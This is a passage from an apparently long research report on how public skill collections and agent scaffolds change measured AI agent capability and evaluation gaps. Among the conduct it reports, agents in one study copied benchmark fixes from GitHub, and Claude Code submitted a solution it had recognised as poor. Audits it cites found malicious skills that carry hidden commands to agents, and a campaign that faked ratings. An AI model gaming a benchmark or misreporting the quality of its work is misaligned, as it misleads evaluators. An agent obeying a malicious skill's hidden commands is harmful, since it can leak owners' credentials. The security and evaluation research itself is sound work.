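| Liao and colleagues | General procedures and rules | Four agents on one model | Benchmark's checker | No memory, and own memory only |
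| Schmidgall and Moor | Research papers | Laboratories in the experiment | Accuracy on 500 problems, with code checked by people | No earlier papers, and separate laboratories |
| EinsteinArena | Solutions, scores and discussion | Anyone | Public checking program | Earlier records only |
| Shapira and colleagues | Advice in a chat | Two agents and the people on their server | Whether the paper downloaded | None |

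The comparisons with an agent's own memory or with separate laboratories come closest to isolating what other agents contribute. In these comparisons, the gains were 5.3 percentage points on GAIA, 8.2 on ALFWorld's unfamiliar rooms and roughly 1.3 on the maths problems. The 17.2-point gain from Kim and colleagues' best ranker isn't comparable, because a store of each agent's own past attempts might have produced some of it.

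All these gains came from stores of records from other tasks in the same benchmark, and the benchmark's checker had already sorted the successes from the failures. An agent searching Moltbook has neither advantage. But the stores were small. A public pool could hold a record of the exact task, and on WebArena such records doubled the success rate.

None of the studies of stored experience gave the comparison group extra computation to match what was used to fill the store, and extra attempts help by themselves. Li and colleagues let agents try 165 GAIA questions three times, updating the lessons after each pass. The share solved at least once rose from 56.4% to 74.6%, but agents without shared lessons would also have solved more questions with three tries than with one. A fair test would give two groups the same models, number of attempts and private notes, and let only one group read what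 its members had posted. Schmidgall and Moor's six laboratories came close to this for probably less than $600, so such a test is affordable on small problems.

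## Adjusting for bad, irrelevant and malicious material

An agent that uses a public collection has to sort the good material from the bad itself, which the agents in most of these tests did not have to do. It may lose the benefit because nobody has posted anything suitable, or because it misses the right item or picks a similar one that does a different job. Even the right item may be out of date or steer the agent away from a method that would have worked better.

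These losses multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suitable item exists for 20% of an agent's tasks, that the agent finds and uses it half the time, and that it then raises the success rate by 16 percentage points, roughly the average gain in *SkillsBench*. The average gain over all tasks is

0.20 × 0.50 × 16 pp = 1.6 pp

This gain is a tenth of what the same material adds when someone gives it to the agent, and it doesn't yet account for any harm caused by items the agent should not have used.

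### Searching 34,000 skills

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, measured these losses one at a time. They collected 34,198 public skills and gave agents a tool for searching them. Three agents then attempted 84 SkillsBench tasks, three times each, under less and less favourable conditions:

| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
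|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked, with orders to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Hand-picked, agent decides what to load | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Agent searches a collection that includes the hand-picked skills | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches the collection without them | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| None | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

Claude gained 15.8 percentage points when the hand-picked skills were in its workspace, 4.7 when it had to search for them, and 3.0 when the collection held only skills written for other purposes. In that last condition, the other two agents did slightly worse than with no skills. Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills mislead weaker models more easily. They may be right, but one agent had only about five fewer successes in 252 attempts and the other about two fewer, which could easily be chance.

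Some of the loss came before any searching. Claude loaded all the hand-picked skills in only 49% of attempts, even though they were already in its workspace. When the researchers added unrelated skills to bring the total to five, that share fell to 31% and the pass rate fell to 43.5%. Searching added to the loss because even the best search method returned only 65.5% of the hand-picked skills in its first five results.

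The SkillsBench tasks were built with skills in mind, so Liu and colleagues also used Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose 89 tasks come with no skills. Searching the public collection raised Claude's pass rate from 57.7% to 61.4% and Kimi's from 46.6% to 50.6%, while Qwen's fell from 44.7% to 44.2%. The average gain was 2.4 percentage points. This is fairly close to measuring the pool gain, since the agents had to find the material themselves, but the collection held only skills and no forum posts.

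### How agents pick the wrong skill

Choosing a skill by its name and description gets harder as the list of installed skills grows. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, describes a controlled test in which agents chose the right skill 96% to 98% of the time with 16 to 32 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. In *Graph-of-Skills* (2026), going from 500 to 2,000 listed skills also tripled the amount of text an agent processed.

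A registry with tens of thousands of skills therefore needs a search program to shortlist them. *SkillRouter* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such programs on about 80,000 skills, many of them nearly alike. For a task that requires transcribing a video on the user's own computer, for example, the pool also includes a skill that sends audio to an online service. The best off-the-shelf program ranked a needed skill first for 68% of tasks when it could read each skill's full text, but for only 24% when it could read just the name and description. The median description has 21 words, while the median set of instructions has 704.

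Zheng and colleagues then trained their own search program on the full text. Averaged over four agents, the pass rate was 14.9% without skills, 32.7% with hand-picked skills and about 28% with the skills the program found. The search kept 71% to 73% of the gain, whereas Claude had kept only 30% of its gain when searching the smaller collection. Specialised search probably explains part of the difference, though the agents and tasks also differed. In both cases the pool included the hand-picked skills, so neither figure includes the loss when nobody has written a suitable skill.

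### SkillNet's ratings and links

In *SkillNet*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to make a much larger collection usable by rating its skills and recording how they fit together. They gathered more than 600,000 candidates and kept over 500,000 after removing duplicates and poor entries. A language model grades each skill on safety, completeness, ease of maintenance, cost and whether it can be carried out. If a skill contains code, the system also runs that code in a sealed environment. The model's grades agreed closely with those of three human reviewers on a random sample of 200 skills.

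SkillNet's links show which skills can replace one another, which are parts of a larger one, which depend on another, and which work well in sequence. An agent that finds a skill for analysing data can follow a link to the one that prepares the data.

Liang and colleagues report 40% higher average rewards and 30% fewer steps in three text simulations, which cover household chores, online shopping and a science laboratory. The 40% is a relative increase, not a gain in percentage points. It is also weak evidence about the 500,000 public skills, because the agents used collections that the researchers had made from expert records of each simulation. The 40% average covers only the three older models in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did much better than those models without help, gained about 10%, and including it lowers the average to roughly 32%.

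The team's own benchmark, SkillNet-Gym, is closer to open conditions, with 159 tasks and a pool of over 2,000 community skills. On average, eight agents found all the skills a task needed only 19% of the time. A specialised search program found them all 59% of the time, but it was allowed ten picks per task, while the agents typically made about four.

### Advice that leaves the agent worse off

An agent can find a skill on the right subject and still do worse with it than without it. Liang and colleagues examined the SkillNet-Gym tasks on which a skill lowered accuracy. In about 60% of these failures, the skill's content was misleading, for instance recommending an unsuitable software library or the wrong threshold. In the other 40%, the agent followed the skill where it conflicted with the task's instructions. Han and colleagues saw the same problem with the template that led an agent to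 put its files in the wrong folder. Agents can also misuse a sound skill. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) describes agents that applied sensible guidance mechanically or overlooked a condition attached to it.

Good advice also goes out of date. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) lists eight kinds of change that can break a skill, including new web addresses, altered interfaces and different login methods. Many of these produce an error that the agent can respond to, but *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) warns that a skill can also go stale without any visible error. Suppose the payments service moves its error message to a different part of the reply. A program based on the old post checks the old place, finds nothing there, and reports that all two thousand invoices have gone out, even if some failed.

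Bad items in a library can outweigh the good ones. In *Not All Skills Help* (2026), an unsorted library lowered GPT-5.1's success rate from 52.5% to 49.9% on the harder tasks of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in simulated apps. On the standard tasks, hiding the skills that tests had shown to be unhelpful raised its success rate from 67.3% to 77.4%. Hiding the most helpful skills made performance worse, so the improvement didn't come merely from giving the agent less to read.

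### Flaws, broad permissions and confirmed malice

Some public skills are deliberately harmful. Estimates of their share range from a fraction of 1% to more than a third, largely because people quote audits that counted different things. Some counted flaws, which are weaknesses that may be accidental, such as careless handling of passwords. Some counted broad permissions, which let a skill do something powerful, such as run commands, and which many useful skills need. Others counted malice, meaning that the author intended harm.

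In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 listings from two marketplaces in July and August. They recorded separately what each skill could do, how serious the resulting exposure was, and whether it looked malicious. Language models judged whether skills were malicious, and repeat scans gave the same verdict 84% of the time. About a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were hacking tools openly published as such, not disguised malware.

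The security firm Snyk examined 3,984 skills, mainly for flaws, in its *Technical Report* (2026). Its automated checks counted malicious code, hidden commands to the agent and suspicious downloads as critical. *Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) reports that people then confirmed 76 malicious payloads.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the strictest definition of a malicious skill, requiring both harmful behaviour and signs that it was intentional. An automated search of 98,380 skills flagged 4,287 as suspicious, and the researchers ran these in sealed environments stocked with fake passwords. Of these, 762 did something that warranted a closer look, and two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious.

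| What the audit counted | Audit | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one powerful ability | Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | 70% |
| Medium or higher exposure, or a specific risk | Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | 49% |
| At least one flaw | *Technical Report* | 3,984 | 36.8% |
| At least one critical flaw | *Technical Report* | 3,984 | 13.4% |
| Judged malicious or suspicious by a model | Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | 5.4% |
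| Malicious payload confirmed by people | Snyk, cited by Wang, Wang and Xu | 3,984 | 1.9% |
| Malicious behaviour confirmed in a test run | Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | 0.16% |

Using Snyk's 36.8% as the share of malicious skills would overstate the confirmed number by a factor of about 19. The 0.16% figure is a minimum, because the researchers ran only the skills that their first search had flagged, for at most a minute each.

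The share of malicious skills can also change quickly, since a few people can upload many skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign on ClawHub in which investigators traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. The attackers inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills appeared above legitimate ones. An agent that relied on the rankings would have encountered malicious skills far more often than one that picked skills at random from the registry.

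### Subtracting the harm

A harmful skill may make the task fail, which lowers the measured success rate. Or it may complete the task while copying the owner's passwords, and the success rate stays the same or rises. The theft matters to an owner deciding whether to install the skill, but it doesn't reduce what the agent can do. Testers should therefore report such damage separately from the pool gain.

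The estimate should include the harm done when agents use unsuitable items. In the invented example, the agent uses a suitable item on 10% of tasks. Suppose that on the other 90% it loads an unsuitable item one time in five, and that this lowers its chance of success by 5 percentage points. The loss is 0.90 × 0.20 × 5, or 0.9 percentage points, which reduces the gain from 1.6 points to 0.7. Even fairly mild harm can cancel much of the benefit because it can occur on nine times as many tasks.

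Skills that are harmless alone can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent with one skill that reads private files and another that contacts an online service can leak the files. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, checked all 211,575 pairs of 651 ClawHub skills that had each passed an individual check. Their software flagged 22% of the pairs, but a human review of a sample upheld only about 18% of the warnings. They project that roughly 4% of all pairs carry a real risk.

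Whether the risk leads to harm depends largely on the model. In tests, one Claude model carried out explicitly harmful requests and another refused them. In a control experiment that varied only the installed skills, compliance was highest with none installed, so the skills did not cause the model to comply. An owner can reduce the risk by keeping certain skills apart or approving each use of the network, but these precautions slow the agent down and rule out some useful combinations.

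### One task and a determined user

The 1.6-point average applies to an agent that takes on whatever tasks it is given and uses whatever its search finds. Someone who cares about a single task can spend days looking for the right item, read and test it, discard bad alternatives, and instruct the agent to load it. If a suitable item exists, the gain on that task may stay near 16 points, ten times the average.

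It could be even larger, because 16 pp is an average over tasks that benefit to very different degrees. The pivot-table skill, for example, helped more than twice as much. If no suitable item exists, though, determination helps only if the user can reach the same goal through a different task for which somebody has posted a method.

Vetting works best when the user can check the result with little effort. Someone with a script for the payments service can send a few test invoices to their own address before sending two thousand to customers. Advice on a long job is much harder to vet when mistakes appear only at the end, especially for a user who lacks the expertise to spot them. On such tasks the gain may be well below 16 pp even after a careful search.

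### Better search, ratings and scanning

These losses may be temporary, since collections could get better at helping agents find good items and avoid bad ones. The evidence for this is strongest for search. SkillNet-Fabric, a later tool from Liang and colleagues, prepares a small guide to the most promising skills for each task, which a model reads before choosing. On SkillsBench, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 46.3% without skills, 60.7% with hand-picked skills and 66.7% with Fabric's selection. The margins of error for the last two scores overlap, so it is safer to conclude that Fabric matched the hand-picked skills than that it beat them. Fabric also writes a plan for the agent, which may account for part of the gain.

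Agents can also adapt what they find. Liu, Ji and colleagues let them attempt the task once and then rewrite the retrieved skills to suit it. Claude's pass rate rose from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the hand-picked skills, but fell from 38.4% to 37.9% when it didn't. On Terminal-Bench, rewriting raised Claude's score from 61.4% to 65.5%, although the extra attempt may itself have helped. Search and rewriting can recover much of the value of useful material in a collection, but they do little to make up for material that is missing.

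More posts would fill some of those gaps but would also make searching harder. When three models chose from a guide limited to 10,000 skills, they selected everything the task needed 58% of the time on average. With all 79,141 skills in the guide, the average fell to 38%.

Ratings based on popularity are weak evidence of quality, and the ClawHub campaign shows that attackers can fake them. Pandey and colleagues found that more popular skills did not tend to be safer on one marketplace, and that safety differed only modestly between the most and least downloaded skills on the other. Paired tests are a better basis for ratings. SkillTester, built by Wang, Wang and Xu, runs the same tasks with and without a skill and scores the difference. But the score is zero whenever the attempt with the skill fails, even if the agent would have succeeded without it. A skill that makes tasks fail can therefore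 get the same score as one that has no effect, so the ratings would need negative scores before agents could use them to avoid harmful advice.

Scanning has had some success, since the registries removed all 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues reported. But automatic scanners often disagree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, 2026) compared three of them on 67,453 skills, and 82% of the skills that received any warning were flagged by only one scanner. More than half of ClawHub's skills contain no code, according to *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), so tools that inspect code can't assess them.

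Strict filtering also removes useful material. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), one scanner reported high-risk findings in 50.4% of about 85,000 ClawHub skills, and another in 28.0%. Suppose blocking every skill the first scanner flags halves the share of tasks with a suitable item, from 20% to 10%. The gain in the invented example, before subtracting harm, then falls from 1.6 to 0.8 percentage points, so the filter improves the agent's success rate only if it prevents more than 0.8 percentage points of failures.

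## Checking how much of the gain evaluators already capture

Public material adds capability that tests miss only where evaluators have nothing as good themselves. Evaluators often have equally good scaffolds, since anyone can install Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, or a free alternative such as OpenCode. If an evaluator's own scaffold gets as much out of a model as these do, better scaffolds don't help explain why deployed agents outperform tested ones, and only the contribution of shared skills and posts remains.

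### Large and small gaps in 2024

In 2024, METR measured how much an outside evaluator could add to a model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. It used 195 test tasks that it had not used while building its scaffolds, including programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. In METR's simplest scaffold, GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks before OpenAI's later training and 30% after it (26 percentage points more, before rounding). METR then improved the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a rating model to pick the best of eight proposed actions at every step. Success rose by another 8 points, to 38%, but this gain was not statistically significant.

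Two public agents of the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model. METR spent only a day or two prompting the untrained model, so its 26-point figure may be too high. The 8-point figure may be too low, because METR lacked full access to the weights and did not try many known techniques.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, got a much larger gain the same year. They retested models on CyberSecEval 2, a Meta benchmark in which a model must find an input that makes a flawed program misbehave. Meta had shown each model the program and required an immediate answer, with no written reasoning. Their scaffold, Naptime, let the model reason, browse the code, run Python and use a debugger, and it checked every answer automatically. On the group of tasks that involve overfilling a program's memory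 buffer, the top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00.

That twentyfold rise came partly from extra attempts. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's scores in Glazunov and Brand's own runs. The memory-corruption scores are from a version of the tasks without an unintended shortcut:

| Setup | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, best of 20 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
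| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, best of 20 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Most of the gain on buffer overflows appeared in a single attempt, but Naptime made little difference on memory corruption until the model could try repeatedly. Meta's setup was also a very weak baseline, so the result is better evidence of how badly a test can understate a model's capability than of how much a competent evaluator would miss.

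Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, and 62.2% with a better scaffold. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who made this comparison, limited their own agent to 50 messages and did not let it choose among several attempts, while the top public scaffolds often used more computation. For January 2026, they forecast scores of 54% with simple scaffolds and 87% with the best ones. On Cybench, a security benchmark, the forecasts were only 11 points apart, probably because fewer people had tuned scaffolds for it.

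In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute tracked the performance gap between simple scaffolds and the best public ones on SWE-bench. The gap was largest in late 2024, when the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. (The institute does not specify whether this increase is relative or in percentage points.) The gap appears to be narrowing in the latest results, which cover models released up to October 2025. This may be because scaffolds have become less important, because scores were nearing the top of the benchmark, or because developers had not yet built good scaffolds for the newest models.

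### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR measures most time horizons with two general scaffolds. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated action. Sceptics doubted that these scaffolds could match commercial products that had received far more engineering work. In February 2026, METR therefore tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It compared the resulting time horizons with its earlier measurements for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

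METR compared the scaffolds by bootstrapping. It drew many random samples from the results, recalculated both time horizons for each sample and counted how often each scaffold had the longer one. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, about what chance alone would produce. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe looked better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

METR tried to test the commercial scaffolds fairly. It added messages about the remaining budget and read transcripts of tasks on which these scaffolds did much worse than its own. It also corrected the scores when stray spaces or line breaks had disqualified correct answers. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Its results in Claude Code still seemed to be improving near that limit, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, but the time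 horizon barely changed. Earlier trials of Claude Code with two older Claude models, and of Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had also shown no major improvement.

The transcripts suggest why a popular product might not score higher in such a test. People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the work as it progresses, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan before recognising that its solution was poor, then submitted it anyway. On a task that allowed only a few queries, it used most of them in an automated script that never printed the results.

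This is good evidence against a very large advantage for the commercial scaffolds, but weaker evidence against a modest one, because the percentages don't show how large a difference the test could have missed. METR also thought that GPT-5-Codex, a related model, might do much better in Codex than GPT-5 did. It doubted that the time horizon would more than double, but even a doubling would be a sizeable gain.

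Time horizons have since become a less useful way to compare scaffolds. Replying to the critical blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR agreed that it could not accurately measure the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The best later comparisons of scaffolds use success rates on fixed sets of coding tasks.

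### Coding tests with newer models

An agent's score can change by several points when nothing about the test has changed. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore compared changes of scaffold with plain reruns. In October, they reported results for seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in three scaffolds. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products, while mini-SWE-agent gives the model a command line and little else. Four of the models attempted most of SWE-bench Verified, with these results in their first runs:

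| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7% | 82.9% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 70.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5% | 66.6% | 69.7% |

These models' average scores in Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points. Opus 5.5 had little room to improve on this set, but its scores were also close on the 45 hardest tasks, where it solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Across all the models, changing the scaffold reversed the outcome on about 13% of the hard tasks, and rerunning the same scaffold reversed about as many.

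Two differences were larger. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode, apparently because OpenCode did not continue replies that had hit the length limit. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, averaged over two runs. Smaller differences on the hard tasks could easily have been missed, since a test with 45 tasks detects a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

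Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found a similar pattern on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% to 50% of them in three open-source scaffolds, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% to 46%. Token use varied far more. Qwen processed about 28,000 tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 1.1 million in another, roughly 40 times as many. The success rates are slightly uncertain because the paper's separate tally has one or two fewer successes for four of the six model-scaffold combinations. By that tally, the largest gap between scaffolds is 10 points instead of 8.

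*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) covers 642 coding tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in whether an agent succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. These shares depend on the models and scaffolds tested. One model, Inkling, did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one scaffold than in the other two.

Scaffold differences of 2 to 5 points matter when measuring the shared pool because the pool's effect can be about as small. On Terminal-Bench, searching a public collection of skills raised success by an average of only 2.4 points. An evaluator who gave agents the pool and a new scaffold at the same time could easily mistake one effect for the other.

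### Larger gaps on research and assistant tasks

CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the benchmark's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. When the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the same model in Claude Code, it scored 78%, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The benchmark's team then marked eight more of its answers correct and removed an impossible task, which raised the score to 95%. The scaffold therefore accounts for 36 points of the gain, and better grading for the other 17. Higher spending doesn't explain the 36 points, since the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists $87 for the Claude Code run and $153 or more for the runs that scored 42%.

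Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, later corrected the benchmark more thoroughly and tested newer models. The table includes both rounds. The developer's scaffold is Claude Code for the Claude models and Codex for GPT-5.4:

| Version | Model | CORE-Agent | Developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 45 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Original, 45 tasks | Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
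| Original, 45 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Original, 45 tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Corrected, 39 tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 90% |
| Corrected, 39 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92% |
| Corrected, 39 tasks | GPT-5.4 | 51% | 95% |

On the corrected tasks, Opus 4.5's gap between Claude Code and CORE-Agent shrank from 36 points to 8, or three tasks out of 39. The faulty tasks may have exaggerated the original gap, but the corrected version also has ten new tasks, which could explain some of the change. Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code, so CORE-Agent is not the worse scaffold for every model.

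GPT-5.4's 44-point gap is too large to be due to chance. The logs show that the model worked quite differently in the two scaffolds. In CORE-Agent, it used an image-reading tool to take answers from figures in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex, where it more often got the paper's code to work. Answers read from figures were reliable when the code had run cleanly, but only about half were right when the model used figures as a fallback after the code had failed.

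Starace's 28-point difference for Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA calls for more caution because a software fault stopped many of Opus's runs in the more structured scaffolds. On the harder questions, Opus scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished, and counting Opus's stopped runs as failures cuts the difference to 14 points.

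The ReAct agent also had different tools: it had an interactive browser instead of web search, and it had no text editor. The other two scaffolds shared the same tools, and their estimated benefits for Opus were nearly equal. Much of the gap could therefore be due to the tools rather than how the scaffold organised the work. Starace also left the models' reasoning mode off to control costs, whereas an evaluator trying to find a model's full ability would turn it on. For GPT-5.5, the scaffolds differed by only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones.

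### Why the comparisons disagree

Many of the largest gaps involve a baseline with something missing or broken. Meta's security test did not allow written reasoning. In a comparison that Liu and Han cite, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A competent evaluator should find such faults by reading transcripts, as METR did, so these gaps are weak evidence of what such an evaluator would miss.

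The type of task also seems to matter. Most software repairs need only a command line to read the code, change it and run the tests, so a minimal scaffold is enough. GAIA and CORE-Bench involve web pages and figures, where an awkward tool can lead the model to use a worse method. This would help explain why the choice of scaffold makes so little difference in the large coding tests, although nobody has compared scaffolds on all these kinds of task under the same conditions.

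Scaffolds matter more when resources are tight. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model's context to 20,480 tokens and each attempt to eight minutes, then compared two versions of a scaffold. One kept the whole conversation, while the other shortened old tool results and stepped in when the model stalled or repeated itself. The second version fully solved 72 of 169 tasks, compared with 43 for the first, a gain of 17 percentage points. The change also helped three other models under the same limits. METR's agents had budgets in the millions of tokens, so they had much less need to save tokens this way.

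Tuning a scaffold on a benchmark can produce a gain that doesn't carry over to other work. Nadgir and colleagues describe how developers adjust prompts, time limits and recovery steps after seeing an agent fail on a fixed set of tasks. METR's 2024 scaffolds gained 8 points without this advantage, because METR had kept the test tasks separate. The public scaffold that scored 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified was tested on tasks that anyone could study. Some of its lead over the simple scaffold may carry over to new tasks, but probably not all of it.

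### General scaffolds and task knowledge

A general scaffold improves how a model works on almost any task, for instance by managing its memory or making it test its answer. Task knowledge helps only with particular jobs. An agent using the payments service, for example, needs to know that a reply with code 200 can contain an error. Neither ReAct nor Claude Code includes that fact. Either scaffold may help the agent discover it, but a shared post can supply it from the start.

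The scaffold comparisons mostly leave such knowledge out, often deliberately. Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds the same four skills, on subjects such as debugging and testing, so that differences in advice would not affect the result. Liu and Han cut off the internet after finding that agents had fetched the actual fix from GitHub in 71% of early DeepSeek and Qwen runs. This was right for comparing scaffolds, because an agent that copies the fix does not need a good scaffold, but it also removed the access to other people's solutions that a shared pool offers.

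Skills can improve a model's performance even in a good commercial scaffold. In *SkillsBench*, hand-picked skills raised Claude Opus 4.7's success rate by 18.2 points when it was already running in Claude Code. Evaluators who used a strong scaffold of their own without those skills would have missed that gain. In the invented example that splits an 18-point gap into parts, these evaluators could close most or all of the 8 points due to the better scaffold. They would still miss the gains from human-written material and agents' posts, although those gains might differ slightly in another scaffold.

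The 2024 gap on SWE-bench Verified reflects both ingredients, because the top scaffolds included prompts for isolating bugs and writing tests. Some of the 29 points therefore come from task knowledge, but Pimpale and colleagues did not measure how many.

### Do commercial scaffolds hide a large reserve?

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement programmers noticed between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. It objects that METR does not test these products. METR replied that it had tested them, along with other scaffolds.

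METR's tests do not fully address the criticism, because programmers usually work with these products interactively. A scaffold that shows its plan and makes corrections easy could help a person finish much more work without improving an agent that runs alone. Testing this would require giving people the same model in different scaffolds and measuring what they complete, which none of these comparisons did.

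The improvement programmers noticed could have come from either Opus 4.5 or a major update to Claude Code, since the two were released together in November 2025. Running the same model in successive versions of a scaffold isolates the scaffold's effect. Liu and Han cite a study that did this with 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold and found no significant rise in scores, though token use nearly doubled. They also cite a benchmark on which scores differed by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold. This evidence covers only particular scaffolds and tasks, but it makes a large, general gain from commercial scaffolds that evaluations miss unlikely, at least when an agent codes alone.

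A reserve of untapped capability is more plausible on work that is hard to check automatically, such as running a small business or handling a long negotiation. Developers can train a model to code by running tests on its output, but they have no equally good signal for these jobs, so training may bring out less of what the model could do. Benchmarks cover such work poorly for the same reason. Evaluators also can't rule out large gains from future methods, even if they can do so for existing scaffolds by testing them.

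### Whether newer models absorb scaffold gains

Early scaffolds made models plan, test their work and try again. Developers can train the next model to do these things unprompted, which leaves less for the scaffold to add. The 26-point gain that METR measured in 2024 came from this sort of training, before METR improved its scaffold.

Scores on SWE-bench fit this account. In the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while for recent Claude and Gemini models the developers' own scaffolds beat the best open-source ones by only 2 to 4 points. mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, reached 76.8% with Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast 54% for simple scaffolds by January 2026, although their method did not account for models that reason at length before answering. But the survey's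 scores came from many sources, so the runs differed in more than the scaffold.

Starace predicted in advance that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, and tested this. On the easier GAIA questions, after excluding the faulty runs, the prediction held within the Claude family. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, the smallest model, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gap was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. The tool differences affect these figures too, but the figures give no reason to expect the gap to disappear on difficult work.

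Some scaffolds help only models that are strong enough to use them. In one attempt at the buffer-overflow tasks, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 0.69 but Gemini 1.5 Flash's by only 0.01. Glazunov and Brand found that smaller models struggled to combine several tools reliably. A scaffold that adds nothing to today's model might therefore help its successor, so an evaluator would have to test it again.

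Training can also tie a model to one scaffold. The CORE-Bench team suggested that Anthropic had tuned Opus 4.5 to work well with Claude Code. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another. If GPT-5.4's low score in CORE-Agent has a similar cause, an evaluator's trusted scaffold could become worse for new models without anyone changing it. Also running each new model in its developer's own scaffold would catch this. Starace argues that testing even one alternative shows whether a score depends heavily on the scaffold.

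### Evaluators who do less

The small gaps in METR's tests reflect years of work on its scaffolds. Other evaluators may miss more of what models can do. UK AISI says it may underestimate models because it often can't fine-tune them, doesn't use the maximum computation and doesn't always try scaffolds built for the task.

A more basic problem is that academic papers often test old or small models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The median gap was 10.45 index points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year.

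The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers do not report when they tested the models, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. Among 746 papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor call this a "publication elicitation gap", but the index points measure which models researchers chose, not how well they elicited them. Papers often leave out information about elicitation altogether. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. When a paper omits this information and reports that AI failed at a task, readers often can't tell whether a current model with ordinary settings would have failed too, let alone one with access to shared skills.

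## Deciding whether a capability test should assume access

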